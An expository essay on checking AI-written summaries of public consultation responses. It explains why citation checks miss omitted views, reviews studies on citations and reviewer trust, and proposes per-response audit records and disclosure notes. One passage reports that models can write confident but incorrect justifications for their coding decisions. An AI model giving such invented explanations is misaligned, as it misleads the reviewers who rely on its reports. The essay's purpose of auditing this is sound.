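Suppose a reviewer opens all 120 responses cited in the bus consultation report. Every quote is genuine, correctly attributed and fair in context. The reviewer changes "Respondents welcomed the proposal" to "Some respondents welcomed the proposal". All 40 claims now pass the citation check, but the report still doesn't mention the 100 people without a smartphone.

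Checking the citations more carefully wouldn't reveal what the report leaves out. A second consultation could have the same 120 cited responses but a different 4,880, of which 3,000 come from people without a smartphone. The same report's citations would be equally accurate for both consultations. A reviewer or program that reads only the cited responses would see the same text in both cases and have no basis for reaching different verdicts. Telling the two consultations apart requires looking at the other 4,880 responses, or at least at information drawn from them.

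A model can get a nearly perfect score for precision, the share of its claims that are supported, by making very few claims. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) tested models on a benchmark built from 157 races for which all the relevant facts were known. Among the leading models, Grok 4.3 had the highest precision, at 0.89, but it covered only 0.46 of the relevant facts and came last when the ranking took coverage into account.

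Bakharia and colleagues saw a similar loss in qualitative data. When they asked the models to merge overlapping themes from different focus groups, about a third of the themes disappeared. Checking the quotes under the remaining themes would not have revealed this, so the researchers merged the themes with a clustering algorithm instead.

The names of some scores make the confusion worse. *Wyvern* (2026), which describes a system for writing reports with citations, follows earlier work in using this measure:

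citation recall = claims supported by their cited sources ÷ all claims in the report

For the corrected bus report, this is 40 ÷ 40, or 100%. Someone approving the report could easily take "citation recall: 100%" to mean that the report covers all the responses, but the formula doesn't include uncited responses. *Wyvern*'s "citation precision" measures how many of the citations are needed or sufficient to support their claims, so it doesn't include uncited responses either.

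*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) uses "citation recall" differently, to compare the sources a system cited with a list of those it should have cited. This does measure coverage, but someone has to draw up the list first. Before relying on a citation recall score, a reader needs to know its denominator to tell whether it measures coverage.

### A formal argument and a test with planted errors

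*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) makes the same argument about answer keys, which are meant to list every acceptable answer to a question. A key can contain a wrong answer or lack a right one. The paper's "Observation 2" imagines a reviewer who can always tell whether a particular answer is right. This reviewer can easily catch a wrong answer because it is written in the key, but can catch a missing one only by thinking of it first.

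Let Ŝ be the key, and let S₁ and S₂ be two possible versions of the complete set of right answers. Suppose that:

S₁ ∩ Ŝ = S₂ ∩ Ŝ, but S₁ \ Ŝ ≠ S₂ \ Ŝ

The two versions agree about every answer in the key and differ about some answers outside it. Unless the reviewer happens to name one of the answers that differ, they will see the same thing in both cases. Similarly, the two bus consultations share every cited response but differ in some of the others.

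The result assumes that the reviewer can't test every possible answer outside the key and has no "coverage certificate", meaning independent evidence of how complete the key is. One such certificate would be the total number of right answers. If there are 12 and the key has 10, the reviewer knows the key is incomplete but still has to find the missing answers.

Reviewers can sometimes notice an omission, which is consistent with Observation 2. For example, a transport planner might well ask about people without smartphones before reading any responses. But the planner can't confirm from the report and its citations alone that nothing else is missing.

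Chen and colleagues also measured how well models find each kind of error. They took 240 definitions and used WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning, to list the words that fit each one. They then asked models to remove wrong words and add missing ones in three versions of each list: the original, one with two wrong words added, and one with two right words removed.

| Reviewing model | Planted additions caught | Planted omissions found | Words wrongly added per correct list |
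|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The two smaller models caught planted additions about six to seven times as often as planted omissions. The largest model's ratio was only 2.3, but partly because it suggested far more words of every kind, including five or six for each list that needed none.

WordNet lacks some synonyms, so the researchers ran another version with a definite answer. They gave GPT-5.1 a set of 15 words, a simple rule such as "contains a double letter", and a list of the words that supposedly fit the rule. It caught 94% of planted additions and 64% of planted omissions, but it also proposed removing words from 64% of the correct lists and adding words to 54% of them. Its detection rate exceeded its false alarm rate by 30 percentage points for additions and 9 points for omissions, and the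 9-point difference could be due to chance.

Observation 2 can't explain this second result, because the model was given all 15 words. It could have tested each one, but apparently didn't do so reliably. This weakness may be temporary. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-5.1 reason before answering, its F1 for writing such lists from scratch rose from 0.67 to 0.98, so reasoning may also help with reviewing them.

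They also report on answer keys from a real school assessment system, where an automated grader attributed 316 failures to missing answers and 33 to wrong ones. The grader repeated its verdict on failed items of this type only 25% of the time, so the ratio of about ten to one is a rough indication at best.

These numbers don't transfer directly to consultation reports. Whether a word contains a double letter has a definite answer, but there is no complete and correct list of themes in 5,000 responses, because two good analysts could group the responses differently. A theme can also be partly present, as when the system put the 25 people without smartphones under a broader heading.

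A missing view is easier to look for than a missing synonym in one respect, because it must be somewhere in the 5,000 consultation responses on file, while the synonym could be any word in the language. The council can't prove that it has found every theme, but it can check whether the system processed every response and where each one ended up, which gives it a partial coverage certificate.

### What a citation check can still reveal

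A reviewer who reads the cited responses in full, not just the highlighted quotes, may come across a view the report leaves out. At the pace of the Department for Transport's staff, reading all 120 would take one to six hours.

The model chose those 120 to illustrate its themes, so they aren't a random sample. A random sample of that size would have about a 91% chance of including at least one person without a smartphone. But the model had put 75 of the 100 people without smartphones under "no reason given" or "other", so it was unlikely to cite them. The reviewer is therefore least likely to read the responses that fit the themes worst.

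A reviewer can also check where in the dataset the citations come from. Copilot took most of its quotes from the first two or three pages of each dataset, some of which were over 150 pages long. *Proud consultant moment* describes a workshop participant who noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had quoted only from the first quarter of her transcripts. That was a single run and could have been a coincidence. But listing the locations takes a few minutes, and a cluster at the beginning is a good reason to find out whether the model used the rest.

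A claim that cites few responses may be inflated. If "many respondents" links to one person, the reviewer should ask how many responses support it. For "Respondents welcomed the proposal", the answer would be 2,600 out of 5,000, and asking would probably bring up the 1,500 opponents as well. It wouldn't bring up smartphones, because no claim mentions them.

Links that also run from every response to the claims it supports would make a bigger difference, because a reviewer could then list the responses that support no claim. With ordinary links from claims to responses, this is what a check can show:

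| Error | Can a citation check show it? | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated or altered quote | Yes | A search of the original data |
| Quote attributed to the wrong person or group | Yes | The respondent's details |
| Quote taken out of context | Yes | The full response |
| Overgeneralisation | Partly: it can show that the evidence is too thin | A count across all responses to correct the wording |
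| Selective emphasis | Rarely: citations may cluster in one part of the data | Counts for each view, and a judgment about purpose |
| Response sorted into the wrong category | Only if the report cites it | The categories of uncited responses |
| Distinct view hidden inside a broader theme | Only if a cited response happens to express it | The other responses under that theme |
| View missing from the report altogether | Only if a cited response happens to express it | The uncited responses |

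## Whether citations make reviewers more careful or less

Citations help reviewers catch errors only if they open the links, and in experiments most people don't open most of them. Citations also seem to make people trust an answer slightly more. Good sources help some people reject a wrong answer, but mainly when the source contradicts what the model wrote. If the problem is an omission, the source usually won't contradict the summary. Most of this research used short factual answers, so it is only indirect evidence about how an official would check a consultation report before signing it off.

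### How citations affect trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recruited 303 people online and asked each to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see no citations, one or five. The citations were small numbers that showed a web address when the participant hovered over them. Some participants got relevant addresses, while others got addresses left over from earlier participants' questions. After each answer, participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 10.

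Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The rise of about 0.4 points is small, roughly a sixth of a standard deviation, and trust was not significantly higher with five citations than with one. The analysis treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

The evidence is weak for the abstract's claim that trust rose even when the citations were random. In the paper's regression, citations raised trust by 0.39 points and making them random lowered it by 0.27, which leaves a gain of about 0.13 over no citations. With roughly 900 ratings in one group and 1,100 in the other, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

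The 0.27 drop is also odd. The two conditions looked the same unless a participant moved the mouse over a citation number, and participants did that for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). Answers with random citations still averaged 7.55 when participants checked them, so those few checks can't account for the whole drop. Some of it may come from differences between the people in the two groups.

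For anyone relying on reviewers to follow links, the 9.8% matters more than the trust ratings. Even that figure overstates how often reviewers checked sources, because it counts moving the mouse over a citation number, which shows only the page's address. About 42% of the participants who had citations moved the mouse over one at least once.

Participants tended to give lower ratings to the answers they checked, but this doesn't show that checking made them sceptical. Ding and colleagues had predicted the link, reasoning that people who already doubt an answer are more likely to check it. Another of their results fits that explanation. After checking a random citation, participants did not rate the chatbot's later answers significantly lower, even though they had just had the chance to see it cite an irrelevant page.

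### When sources help people reject a wrong answer

The best evidence in favour of sources is *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 308 people eight hard factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. With each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether the answer included an explanation and whether it included three clickable sources.

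| What participants saw | Agreed with a correct answer | Agreed with a wrong answer | Confidence after a wrong answer (1 to 7) | Wanted to ask a follow-up after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 | 65.3% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 | 27.6% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 | 47.1% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 | 25.6% |

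Adding sources to a bare answer cut agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points and raised agreement with correct ones by six. Explanations, however, made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong.

The conditions favoured sources, which were all real and relevant and tended to be accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that junk sources or broken links would presumably not help and could even make a response look more trustworthy. Most people in a pilot study had also got the questions wrong, which partly explains why so many participants accepted Theta's mistakes.

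When Theta was wrong, about two thirds of participants' answers matched its answer, even with good sources. Most people (189 of the 308) never clicked on a source. On the questions Theta got wrong, participants were right 37.0% of the time when they clicked on a source, compared with 24.2% when they had sources but didn't click. Some of that difference is probably due to the kind of person who clicks rather than to the clicking itself.

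An AI-written consultation report is most like the bottom row of the table, since it gives conclusions, supporting detail and links together. Sources helped less there, reducing agreement with wrong answers by only six points. Participants were also more confident after a wrong answer than in any other row, and only a quarter wanted to ask anything further. That is a bad sign for finding omissions, because reviewers often have to ask about things the report doesn't mention.

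Participants in this experiment could catch an error by noticing a conflict. In their written comments, 45 of them said they had gone against Theta when its answer clashed with the sources. They also did better when an explanation contradicted itself: agreement with the wrong answer was 69.7%, against 83.3% for explanations that were wrong but consistent. (Only three of the explanations contradicted themselves, so this result depends heavily on those three questions.)

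An omission usually produces no such conflict, so there is little reason to expect the ten-point benefit to carry over.

### What people do with the links

People who do check may still check only what the system shows them. *Who says that's true?* (Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari) followed 30 people as they used Google and generative AI to look into everyday questions about science, health and food. With AI, many participants stopped opening and comparing several sources and instead checked whether the chatbot had accurately represented the sources it had chosen to show. Almost nobody asked it for evidence or asked why it had chosen those sources.

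This is a small study of everyday searching, and professional analysts may be more demanding. But checking a chatbot against its own sources is the same procedure as checking a report's citations, and both miss whatever the system didn't cite. A reviewer of the bus report would do better to ask why the system picked those three responses and what the others under the same theme look like.

*PaperTrail* (2026) tested whether more detailed links to sources help, with 26 researchers who used a model's answers to questions about academic papers. One version of the software had ordinary citations, and the other matched individual claims in the answer with claims and evidence from the papers. The detailed version significantly reduced participants' trust in the answers, but they edited the text about as much as they did with ordinary citations. Lower trust helps a report's reader only if it leads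 someone to correct the report, which it apparently didn't do here. Time pressure, a slow system and a complicated interface all hindered participants.

Links also don't show reviewers where to start, so someone with an hour to check the bus report's 40 claims and 120 links has to guess. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) points out that ChatGPT and NotebookLM (Google's tool for working with a set of documents) link statements to their sources but don't indicate which statements are most likely to be wrong.

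Studies of these tools often measure whether people like the links, which doesn't show whether the links help them find errors. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people rated the usefulness of the passages that the software offered as evidence. They found the amount of information about right 82% of the time, although long passages were hard to interpret.

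### How many omissions people find when they look

The participants in these studies weren't looking for omissions. Most of the evidence on people who do look for them comes from medicine, where models now draft clinical notes and summarise patient records.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had three clinicians review model-written summaries of doctor-patient conversations and hospital records. The clinicians had the source text and had to highlight important content missing from the summary, then edit the summary. In 38 reviews without further help, they found 50.4% of the omissions on average and took 11.4 minutes per review.

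GPT-5 wrote the answer key, using a human-written summary as a guide to what mattered, but people disagree about what matters. When two clinicians independently labelled a sample of documents, their F1 agreement on which sentences were important omissions was 0.85 for hospital records and 0.72 for conversations. GPT-5's agreement with the clinicians was a little lower, at 0.80 and 0.66. Some of the "missed" omissions are therefore sentences that a competent clinician would have been willing to leave out, so the result does not mean that reviewers have an even chance of noticing a serious omission.

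The clinicians also had many omissions to find. The hospital records averaged 115 sentences, and GPT-5 judged about 56 of them to be important and missing from the summary. Few people would highlight 56 sentences in eleven minutes, and a clinician who marked only the ten most serious omissions would have scored badly despite doing a useful job. The study doesn't report detection rates by seriousness, which someone approving a summary would want to know.

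In another 37 reviews, the clinicians had software that flagged source sentences the summary might have missed. Their own highlights then covered 60.3% of the omissions, an improvement that could be due to chance. The highlights and flags together covered 79.0%, with no increase in reviewing time. But when Bedi and colleagues ran an automated check on the edited summaries, they found that omissions had fallen by similar amounts with and without the flags. As in the *PaperTrail* study, drawing people's attention to a problem didn't clearly improve the text.

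Other studies have found very different detection rates. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, put the published range for human reviewers at about 25% to 92%, with the higher figures coming from easier tasks. The lowest figures come from a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians reviewing text with planted errors caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions and roughly the same share of other objective errors.

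The smaller models that Chen and colleagues tested on word lists caught planted additions six or seven times as often as planted omissions. If physicians catch both kinds of error equally often, people may not share the models' weakness at spotting omissions, and a careful human reader could make up for it.

However, the physicians did not have the source document, so they presumably found omissions by knowing what a text of that kind ought to contain. Working without the source also makes other errors harder to catch, since a wrong but plausible detail looks just like a correct one. The two rates might be equal because the physicians were badly placed to find either kind of error. We can't tell from the experiment whether, with the source, they would have caught far more of the wrong details than of the omissions or improved equally at both.

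It does suggest that experts can find some omissions without reading the source. Before opening the bus report, a transport planner could list the concerns they would expect, such as cost, waiting times, and access for people without smartphones. Making the list first matters because a fluent report with ten sensible themes can easily seem complete. The list takes a few minutes, though it will only cover concerns that occur to the planner.

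### Why 5,000 responses are harder than one medical record

A clinician can read a 115-sentence hospital record in one sitting. Even if each response to the bus consultation were only two sentences long, the responses would total 10,000 sentences, nearly 90 times as many. Checking them all at the pace of the Department for Transport's staff would take 50 to 250 hours. The reviewer has access to every response but will read few of them, so in practice they are closer to Biro's physicians, who didn't have the source, than to Bedi's clinicians, who did.

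Shorter summaries also leave more out. Across the five kinds of medical text that Bedi and colleagues examined, summaries a little over half the length of their source omitted about 10% of the source sentences they should have included. When the source was 7 to 13 times as long as the summary, the figure was 44% to 61%. The texts differed in other ways, so length may not be the only reason. The bus report has one claim for every 125 responses. A reviewer who looks for omissions will find thousands, nearly all harmless, and the hard part is recognising the few that would change the decision.

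A missing view is also more spread out than a missing medical fact. If a summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, a clinician who reads the relevant line of the record will immediately see that it matters. The smartphone problem is scattered across 100 responses, one in every 50 on average. The first one a reader sees looks like one person's difficulty, and they have to remember it when the next one turns up, perhaps an hour later and in different words. If five people split the responses at random, each will see about 20 of the 100 that mention the problem, and none will know how many the others have seen unless they compare notes.

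Clinicians also benefit because medical notes follow a familiar pattern. Someone used to seeing a list of allergies will notice when there isn't one. The only topics a consultation report has to cover are the questions the council chose to ask, and people often raise things the council didn't ask about.

### The missing experiment

No one seems to have published an experiment comparing how many omissions analysts find in the same thematic report with and without links, though it would not be especially hard to run. *PaperTrail* comes closest, but it measured trust and editing, and its participants were checking answers about academic papers.

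The study would start with a real consultation of about 1,000 responses. Checking them all at the department's pace would take 10 to 50 hours, so nobody could do it in a half-day session. Two experienced analysts would read everything beforehand and agree on a complete report. The researchers would then produce several versions, each omitting one theme that both analysts considered important to the decision. Some omitted themes should be common and others rare. Every theme should appear in some versions and be absent from others, so that an unusually obvious theme doesn't distort the results.

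Removing a theme cleanly takes care. When Fox and colleagues tried to delete every trace of a fact from medical notes, 55 of 126 attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Someone who hasn't seen the original should read each altered report to check that no stray reference or missing number makes the gap obvious.

The participants should be people who approve such reports for a living. The researchers would assign them at random to one of three groups:

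| Group | What reviewers receive |
|---|---|
| No links | The report and a searchable file of all responses |
| Claim-to-source links | The same, plus links from each claim to its supporting responses |
| Links and uncited responses | The same, plus a view of every response that no claim cites, arranged by the category the system gave it |

Every group needs the full file of responses. Otherwise only the third group could look beyond the cited text, and its success would prove very little.

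Telling reviewers to look for a missing theme would make them more thorough than they would be at work. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud while a researcher observed them, and they clicked on sources 63.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. Reviewers should therefore start with the ordinary task of deciding whether to approve the report and listing any changes it needs. The researchers should tell them that something might be missing only after they finish, then give them more time to look. Comparing the two stages would show how much reviewers miss because they don't think to search.

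The main outcome is the share of reviewers who name the missing theme. Before the second stage, the researchers should also ask reviewers how confident they are that the report leaves out nothing important. If the group with links were more confident than the group without them but found no more omissions, the links would be giving false reassurance. The researchers should give some reviewers the complete report to measure how often people object to omissions that aren't there. Since reviewers don't always correct the problems they notice, they should also produce a final version of the text for independent analysts to check for the missing theme.

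The number of reviewers needed depends on the size of the effect. If the view of uncited responses raised detection from 30% to 50%, a study with one planted omission per reviewer would need about 93 reviewers per group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A rise from 30% to 35%, perhaps more realistic for ordinary links, would require nearly 1,400 per group. Having each person review several reports would reduce the number needed, but anyone who finds an omission in the first report will probably look harder at the next.

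## Recording what happened to every response

Finding a missing view among the uncited responses is much easier if the software recorded what happened to each one. The basic tool is a response record, a table with one row per response that shows how the system coded it, whether the report cites it and why the system set it aside, if it did. This record is part of an audit trail, the data, decisions and intermediate products that an outsider needs to retrace an analysis. Qualitative researchers have long kept audit trails. Software can easily save most of this material while it runs, but a team that didn't save it may be unable to reconstruct it later.

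### Where audit trails come from

*Expert qualitative researchers and the use of audit trails* (Cutcliffe and McKenna, 2004) traces the audit trail to a 1983 doctoral dissertation by E. S. Halpern, which borrowed from financial auditing. Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba's 1985 book *Naturalistic Inquiry* drew heavily on Halpern and made the audit trail one of the main techniques for showing that qualitative findings come from the data rather than the researcher's biases.

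Halpern listed six kinds of material to keep. The middle column below gives examples from *Trustworthiness*, a University of Connecticut teaching page, and the last column adapts them to an analysis run by a model.

| Halpern's category | In a study done by hand | In an analysis run by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Recordings, field notes, survey results | Every response as received, with an ID number, including any that the team removed |
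| Data reduction and analysis products | Condensed notes, working hypotheses | Cleaned text, batches, codes, and the long list of themes before condensation |
| Data reconstruction and synthesis products | Themes, findings, final report | Each draft of the codebook and the report, and every merge and deletion with its reason |
| Process notes | Notes on method | Model version, settings, dates, failed batches, and human edits with names and reasons |
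| Intentions and dispositions | Proposal, personal notes, expectations | The purpose of the consultation, the analysis plan, and what the team expected to find |
| Instrument development | Pilots, draft forms, surveys | Every version of each prompt, with test results and the reason for each change |

Old prompts can be important to keep, because a team that keeps rewriting a prompt until the themes look right may be steering the model towards the themes it expected. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues (2025) went through eight versions of their coding prompt while analysing 15 interviews with software engineers, and disclosed their prompts so that others could examine them.

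The team should also save what the model produced at each stage. The same prompt can give different themes on a second run, and the company that runs the model may withdraw it.

Lincoln and Guba wanted the auditor to be someone outside the study. They also saw some advantage in bringing the auditor in only when the work was nearly finished, so that the researchers couldn't win the auditor over. The auditor first judges whether the process was acceptable, then whether the data support the findings. The second step includes checking whether the inferences are logical, whether the category labels fit, and how far the researcher's bias affected the result.

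For the bus consultation, an analyst from another council could do the audit, since the company that sold the software has too much at stake. *Reflections and review on the audit procedure* recommends that researchers report their relationship with the auditor and the purpose of the audit, and make the audit trail available for review. If the auditor arrives only at the end, the council needs to decide before the first run which records to keep.

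### What a complete record can't prove

Cutcliffe and McKenna argue that an audit trail may do little to make findings credible, because two people can reason logically from the same evidence to different conclusions. Their example is the close observation of suicidal patients, which often fails to prevent suicide. Some nurses conclude that observers need better training, others that patients need a different kind of care. So an auditor who disagrees with a researcher's conclusion hasn't shown that the researcher reasoned badly.

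They also argue that expert researchers work partly by intuition and often can't explain how they reached an insight. On this view, a missing audit trail needn't count against an expert, and readers should judge findings by how useful they are. In a commentary published with the paper, Tina Koch replies that this treats the audit trail too narrowly. Koch regards readers as the ultimate auditors, and a journal of the researcher's decisions can help them judge whether an interpretation is credible, even if they would have reached a different one.

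The sceptics have a good point about interpretation, but it applies much less to record-keeping. Reasonable analysts can disagree about whether "distrust of the council" is a good theme, but not about whether response 1,840 reached the model or which category it ended up in.

Usefulness is also a poor test for omissions. A planner could find the bus report very useful and learn only when the service opens that people without smartphones can't book.

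A report can still be bad even when the trail is complete. The council could save every prompt, draft and merger, and the system would still have filed 60 people with a good reason under "no reason given", though the trail would make it possible to find them.

### One row per response

Here are three invented rows from the bus consultation's response record:

| ID | Response | Theme generation | Category | Cited in | Why set aside |
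|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0212 | "Better than waiting an hour in the rain" | Processed | "Shorter waits" | Claim 6 | |
| 1840 | "I don't have a smartphone" | Processed | "No reason given" | None | Model found no reason |
| 3095 | "I can't book, I've no smartphone" | Batch failed | "Booking is difficult" | None | |

The theme generation column would show when batches fail silently at that stage, as they can in ThemeFinder. Response 3095 has a category, so without this column nobody would know that the model generated the themes without that response.

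The last column works best with a short, fixed list of reasons, such as "duplicate", "blank", "processing failed" and "fits no theme". It should distinguish responses the model skipped from those it classified as irrelevant. The software used by Tamme and colleagues did not make this distinction.

For each response the report doesn't cite, software can work out whether any claim covers the response's theme. If 300 responses share a theme that no claim covers, the reviewer will see that at once. The model shouldn't have to explain why it didn't cite a particular response. It picked three for each claim without rejecting the other 4,880 one by one, so asking for reasons would produce thousands of explanations made up afterwards.

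The record should also have a row for every response the council received, with each one assigned to a theme or a leftover category, or marked as removed or failed. If 5,000 people responded and the record has 4,950 rows, someone needs to find the 50 missing responses before anyone discusses the themes.

In the bus consultation all 5,000 are there. Suppose, as is likely, that the 120 cited responses all have at least one theme. The record then gives these totals:

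| Category | All responses | Cited | Uncited | Uncited people without a smartphone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one theme | 4,400 | 120 | 4,280 | 25 |
| "No reason given" | 450 | 0 | 450 | 60 |
| "Other" | 150 | 0 | 150 | 15 |
| Total | 5,000 | 120 | 4,880 | 100 |

The council wouldn't have the last column, since the purpose of the exercise is to find those people. But the other columns limit the search for missing material to 4,880 uncited responses, 600 of which have no proper theme. Staff can count these responses, read them or take a sample.

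The 600 responses are the obvious place to start. One in eight comes from a person without a smartphone, compared with one in 50 in the whole consultation. Reading all 600 would take 6 to 30 hours at the pace of the Department for Transport's staff, but a reader would probably notice the complaint long before finishing.

The responses from the 25 people under a broader theme are much harder to find. Like response 3095, they have a category and no reason for being set aside. A search for uncoded responses won't return them, and they count as successes in the 88% of responses with at least one theme. They make up about one in 170 of the 4,280 uncited responses that have a theme.

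Keeping the original code next to the final theme would help reviewers notice when a merger had lost something important, such as when "no smartphone" became "booking is difficult". ThemeFinder maps responses straight to final themes, so it has no original code to keep. A team could ask the model to note each response's main point in a few words before giving it the codebook, but that would mean processing all the text again, and the model could still miss the main point.

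One row per response is also too coarse for long or mixed answers. If the report quotes only the praise from the passenger who loves the new buses but has no smartphone, the record will still mark the whole response as cited. A two-hour interview could count as cited because of one quoted sentence. For interviews, a row per passage is better. Martinez Montes and colleagues had their models return each passage with its codes, an explanation and a flag for sensitive content.

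If a supplier provides no record, the council can make a basic one by searching the data for the report's quotes. The responses that match are cited, and the rest are uncited. This won't recover the categories, so staff would have 4,880 responses to look through and no basis for choosing which 600 to read first.

### A system with "full provenance"

*Automated Thematic Analysis for Clinical Qualitative Data* (Yi, Nguyen and colleagues, March 2026) describes a system with "full provenance". The system links each theme to its subthemes, each subtheme to its codes, and each code to quotes and the transcript turns they came from. Every item has a permanent ID.

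The system also logs what its model-driven "agents" do. Each entry records the agent, its action, the inputs and outputs, the time, and a justification. When an agent merges two codes, for example, the log lists both old codes and the new one. This is much better than a final list of themes alone, because a reviewer can reconstruct how a theme changed between rounds.

The paper's own example also shows that a complete chain of links can include a questionable one. The theme "Emotional and psychological impacts" leads to a subtheme about the need for counselling, then to the code "Proactive information acquisition for child health decisions", and then to a participant who thinks counselling should be mandatory. A code about seeking information is an odd fit for a request for counselling, so someone still has to read the links and judge whether they make sense.

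The system's record of discarded material is less complete. It logs deletions during the final refinement, but an earlier clean-up step merges rare codes into broader ones and drops any that have no broader code to join. The paper doesn't specify whether those dropped codes are logged too. In the bus consultation, a rare code for "no smartphone" could be dropped at this step or merged into "booking is difficult".

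The paper also doesn't describe a list of passages that aren't quoted under any code. The system could probably produce one easily. Every turn in a transcript has an ID, so removing the quoted turns from the full list would leave the unquoted ones.

The evaluation didn't test whether the record helps anyone find an error. It measured the quality of the codebooks on five datasets, using the average of five scores, and the system came first on four of them against six alternatives. One of the five scores, "reusability", is the share of codes that the model uses again on text it hasn't seen:

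reusability = codes used on new text ÷ all codes in the codebook

A code for a view held by 2% of people is less likely to appear in the new text than a code for a common view, so dropping it would tend to raise this score. That is the wrong incentive for anyone worried about minority themes. Another score, "coverage", favors keeping rare codes, because a model judged whether the codes captured everything essential in a passage. But the model judged only five sampled passages at a time, so it could easily miss a rare view.

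Yi and colleagues also compared the system's themes with human ones on two sets of transcripts about children's heart conditions. For each generated theme, they found the most similar human theme, and the average similarity was about 0.49 on both sets. This is closer to a test of precision than of recall, because missing a human theme completely wouldn't have lowered the average.

A record can also start from the contribution instead of the finding. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a "Participation Ledger" that links what people contributed to an AI project with the changes that followed. The documents Mushkani reviewed from four urban projects described participation mainly in narrative form, which makes it hard to trace one person's contribution to a result. The ledger is still a proposal, tested so far for little more than whether its data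 format works, but the idea suits consultations. A council could add a column to the response record for what it decided about each concern, so that residents could also find out what happened to their concerns after the report.

### Invented reasons, long logs and private data

Software can reliably log that it merged two codes at 10:42. The model's explanation for the merger is weaker evidence, because a model can write a plausible reason that has little to do with what produced its output. *DeTAILS* (Sharma, Cochrane and Wallace, 2025) cites an earlier study in which GPT-4 sorted text into broad categories well but sometimes gave confident, incorrect justifications.

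A reviewer should therefore check the logged reason. If the reason given for merging two codes is "both codes concern booking", the reviewer can read a few responses under each code and see whether they describe the same problem. Human notes can be unreliable too, as Cutcliffe and McKenna's account of intuition implies, but the person who wrote them can at least answer questions about them.

Full logs can also be far too long to read. With ThemeFinder's batch sizes, the bus consultation needs 100 requests to generate themes and 250 to sort the responses, not counting those that merge and refine the themes. The full-provenance system produces even more material. At the settings used in its evaluation, the 28 transcripts in the larger heart dataset would yield more than 3,000 codes before any merging.

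An auditor should start with a one-page summary of the totals at each stage, which will show where responses disappeared, rather than read the log from the top. The auditor can then trace some responses through the log to the report, and some of the report's claims back to the responses. Tracing works only if the log is searchable and uses the same ID numbers throughout.

Privacy is the strongest reason not to publish everything. A response about a disability, a hospital appointment and a particular bus stop could identify someone even without a name. People with unusual views or circumstances are the easiest to recognise, and they are also the people an omission check is meant to find. The prompts also contain the responses, so a log of every prompt is a second copy of the personal data.

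Keeping the record private isn't enough if the text has already gone to an outside company. Partly for this reason, Sharma and colleagues built their tool so it can also run models on the researcher's own computer. For most councils, the practical answer is to publish the totals, prompts and codebooks, and let an auditor see the individual rows under a confidentiality agreement. Flagging sensitive passages, as in the software engineering study, can speed up redaction but won't catch every one.

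### What to disclose with the report

Published studies often report too little about how they used a language model. *The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research* (Kempny, Frings and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies published between January 2020 and May 2025. Three quarters of them gave no model settings, 45% didn't specify how the researchers had accessed the model, and 13% gave no details of the prompts. In 97% of the studies, people verified the model's output, but they may not have looked for omissions.

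*GUIDE-LLM* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) now provides better guidance, in a checklist for behavioural and social science. Researchers using it should report the exact model version and date of access, the settings, the full prompts and how the prompts changed. They should also report who checked the output, how they chose what to check, whether they excluded any data during cleaning, and how they handled personal information.

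All of this belongs in a methods note for a consultation report, but *GUIDE-LLM* has no item for how many responses fit no theme or how many aren't cited for any claim. The council could complete the checklist without mentioning the 600 responses in its leftover categories.

COREQ, a widely used 2007 checklist for reporting interviews and focus groups, predates language models. *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline* sets out a plan to update it with a more specialised guideline, COREQ+LLM. The planned topics include prompts, model settings, validation, bias and the qualifications of the people operating the model.

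The Consultation Institute's *AI in Public Consultation* comes closer to addressing omissions. The institute, a UK body that advises on public consultations, wants authorities to disclose where they used AI, how people reviewed the results and how the analysis preserved minority views. It sells reviews of consultation analysis, so it stands to gain from high standards, but these requests are reasonable.

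The council should publish the final codebook with a count for each theme, the longer list that came before it, and the mergers and deletions in between. It should also name whoever holds the full record and explain who can inspect it. The most useful part of the methods note could be very short:

> We received 5,000 responses. The system assigned at least one theme to 4,400, filed 450 under "no reason given" and filed 150 under "other". Staff read [number] of those 600 and moved [number] to a different category. This report cites 120 responses.

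A council that had read none of the 600 would have to print a zero, which is a good incentive to read some.

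## Checking the theme list before responses are sorted into it

The response record shows which category each response was sorted into, but the categories come from the theme list. If a view has no entry in the codebook, no later step can count it. In the bus consultation, a model that sorted all 5,000 responses perfectly into the 10 listed themes would still report nothing about smartphones. At best, it would put the 100 people's responses under "other". One extra line in the codebook, such as "can't book without a smartphone", would have given the council a count close to 100.

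After its pilots, the Department for Transport also recommends spending staff time on validating the themes and interpreting the results, and it treats a formal check of the sorting as optional. Evaluations of the UK government's Consult tool have focused on sorting, which is easier to score, but the Scottish evaluation is also very informative about the theme list because officials there read every response.

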